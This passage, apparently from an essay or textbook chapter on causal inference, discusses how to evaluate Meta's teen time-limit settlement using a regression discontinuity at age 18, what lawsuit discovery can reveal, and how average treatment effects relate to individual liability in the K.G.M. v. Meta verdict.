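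Even without a lottery, an auditor can make a useful comparison because the limits apply only to minors. Users a few weeks short of 18 should be much like users who have just turned 18, except that the younger ones have the limits. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity*, and they can use the eighteenth birthday as an instrument. Not everyone's access will change that day, because some 17-year-olds will have a parent's permission to exceed the limits. The agreement's accuracy targets also allow commercial age checks to misclassify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and users whose age Meta has not checked within 14 days get the teenage settings, even if they are older. If 80% of users just under 18 have the limits and 10% of those just over 18 do, the analyst divides the difference in wellbeing by 0.70.

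The resulting LATE applies to people around 18 whose limits end on time. It doesn't cover 13-year-olds or teenagers determined enough to get around the age check, who may be the heaviest users. Other changes can happen at 18, such as finishing school or leaving home, but few people do either on their exact birthday.

Greene (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, calls the settlement a bad deal for all internet users and especially for teenagers. Randomising the introduction of the time limits would show whether they help the teenagers who get them, but not whether any benefit outweighs the harm to users' privacy or freedom.

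### What lawsuits disclose

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other and question its employees under oath. Outsiders rarely have this power, and without such lawsuits they would probably not know how few teenagers used Take a Break. But the process produces only existing records, and courts often keep them confidential unless they come up at trial. Lawyers also select evidence to win a case, so an auditor who sees three damaging memos doesn't know what the other experiments found.

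Disclosure can also discourage research. Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026) reports Volichenko's testimony that a manager told him the wellbeing team existed partly to protect Meta from coming lawsuits. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that in a separate trial in Tennessee, a senior Meta analyst argued against publishing the company's user research because people would misinterpret it. A company that expects its surveys to be used against it in court has a reason to stop asking users how they feel, but it could not stop if rules required the measurement.

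The settlement does not resolve claims by individuals and school districts, so more internal documents may come out. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) listed another Los Angeles trial, due in July, over Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat.

### One plaintiff and an average

In the best-known verdict so far, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for harm to Kaley, the 20-year-old plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. Her lawyers argued that Instagram and YouTube were deliberately addictive, while the companies replied that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds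 Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that Kaley's lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a *substantial factor* in causing her harm. Under California's standard jury instructions, such a factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The jury therefore had to assess one person's potential outcomes, using her history and testimony. A local average treatment effect (LATE) is an average over many people and may describe none of them. It can be zero when an app seriously harms some users but helps others enough to offset that harm, or large and negative even if a particular plaintiff would have been just as ill without the app.

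An experiment can still give a court a minimum for the share of depression cases that an app caused. Suppose 10% of compliers become depressed if they use the app and 8% do if they don't. The app must have caused depression in at least 2% of compliers, which is a fifth of the cases among those who use it. The true share could be higher, because the app may also have protected some people. If it protected 8% and harmed 10%, it caused every case among its users. The share could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, so the experiment cannot determine whether the app probably caused a given user's depression. If the app never protects anyone, the share is exactly 20%, and most depressed users would have been depressed anyway. Facts about a particular plaintiff may still show that the app caused her depression.

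Experiments on leaving Facebook also compare using it with staying away, whereas a claim of negligent design compares the app with a more carefully designed version of itself. Judges told the jurors in Los Angeles not to consider the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw. Setting content aside would be hard with a recommendation, because its effect depends on both the recommender's methods and the video it picks. An experiment that turned autoplay off for a random half of users, and otherwise left their feeds alone, would come closer to testing a design feature, although people without autoplay might also end up watching different videos.

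In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the verdicts treat editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and so undermine the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He also disputes the science, quoting Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but not for the vast majority of users. Masnick concludes that social media does not seem inherently harmful to children, and that broad restrictions hurt many people it helps.

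The critics are right that one verdict is not evidence of widespread harm, and the small average effects found in deactivation experiments fit their view. But those averages do not show that the jury was wrong about Kaley, who could belong to the small group that Nesi describes. Nesi thinks that reserving the word for such people strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable.

The critics' point is stronger against limits that apply to every teenager. Suppose a nightly block improves wellbeing by 0.30 standard deviations for the 5% of teenagers who cannot stop scrolling, and lowers it by 0.02 for the rest, who lose a harmless chat with friends. The average effect is 0.05 × 0.30 − 0.95 × 0.02 = −0.004, so the block does slightly more harm than good. If it lowers the others' wellbeing by only 0.01, the average effect is +0.0055. Detecting an effect that small would take more than half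 a million survey answers in each group. A regulator would still have to decide how much inconvenience to most teenagers is worth a large benefit to a few.
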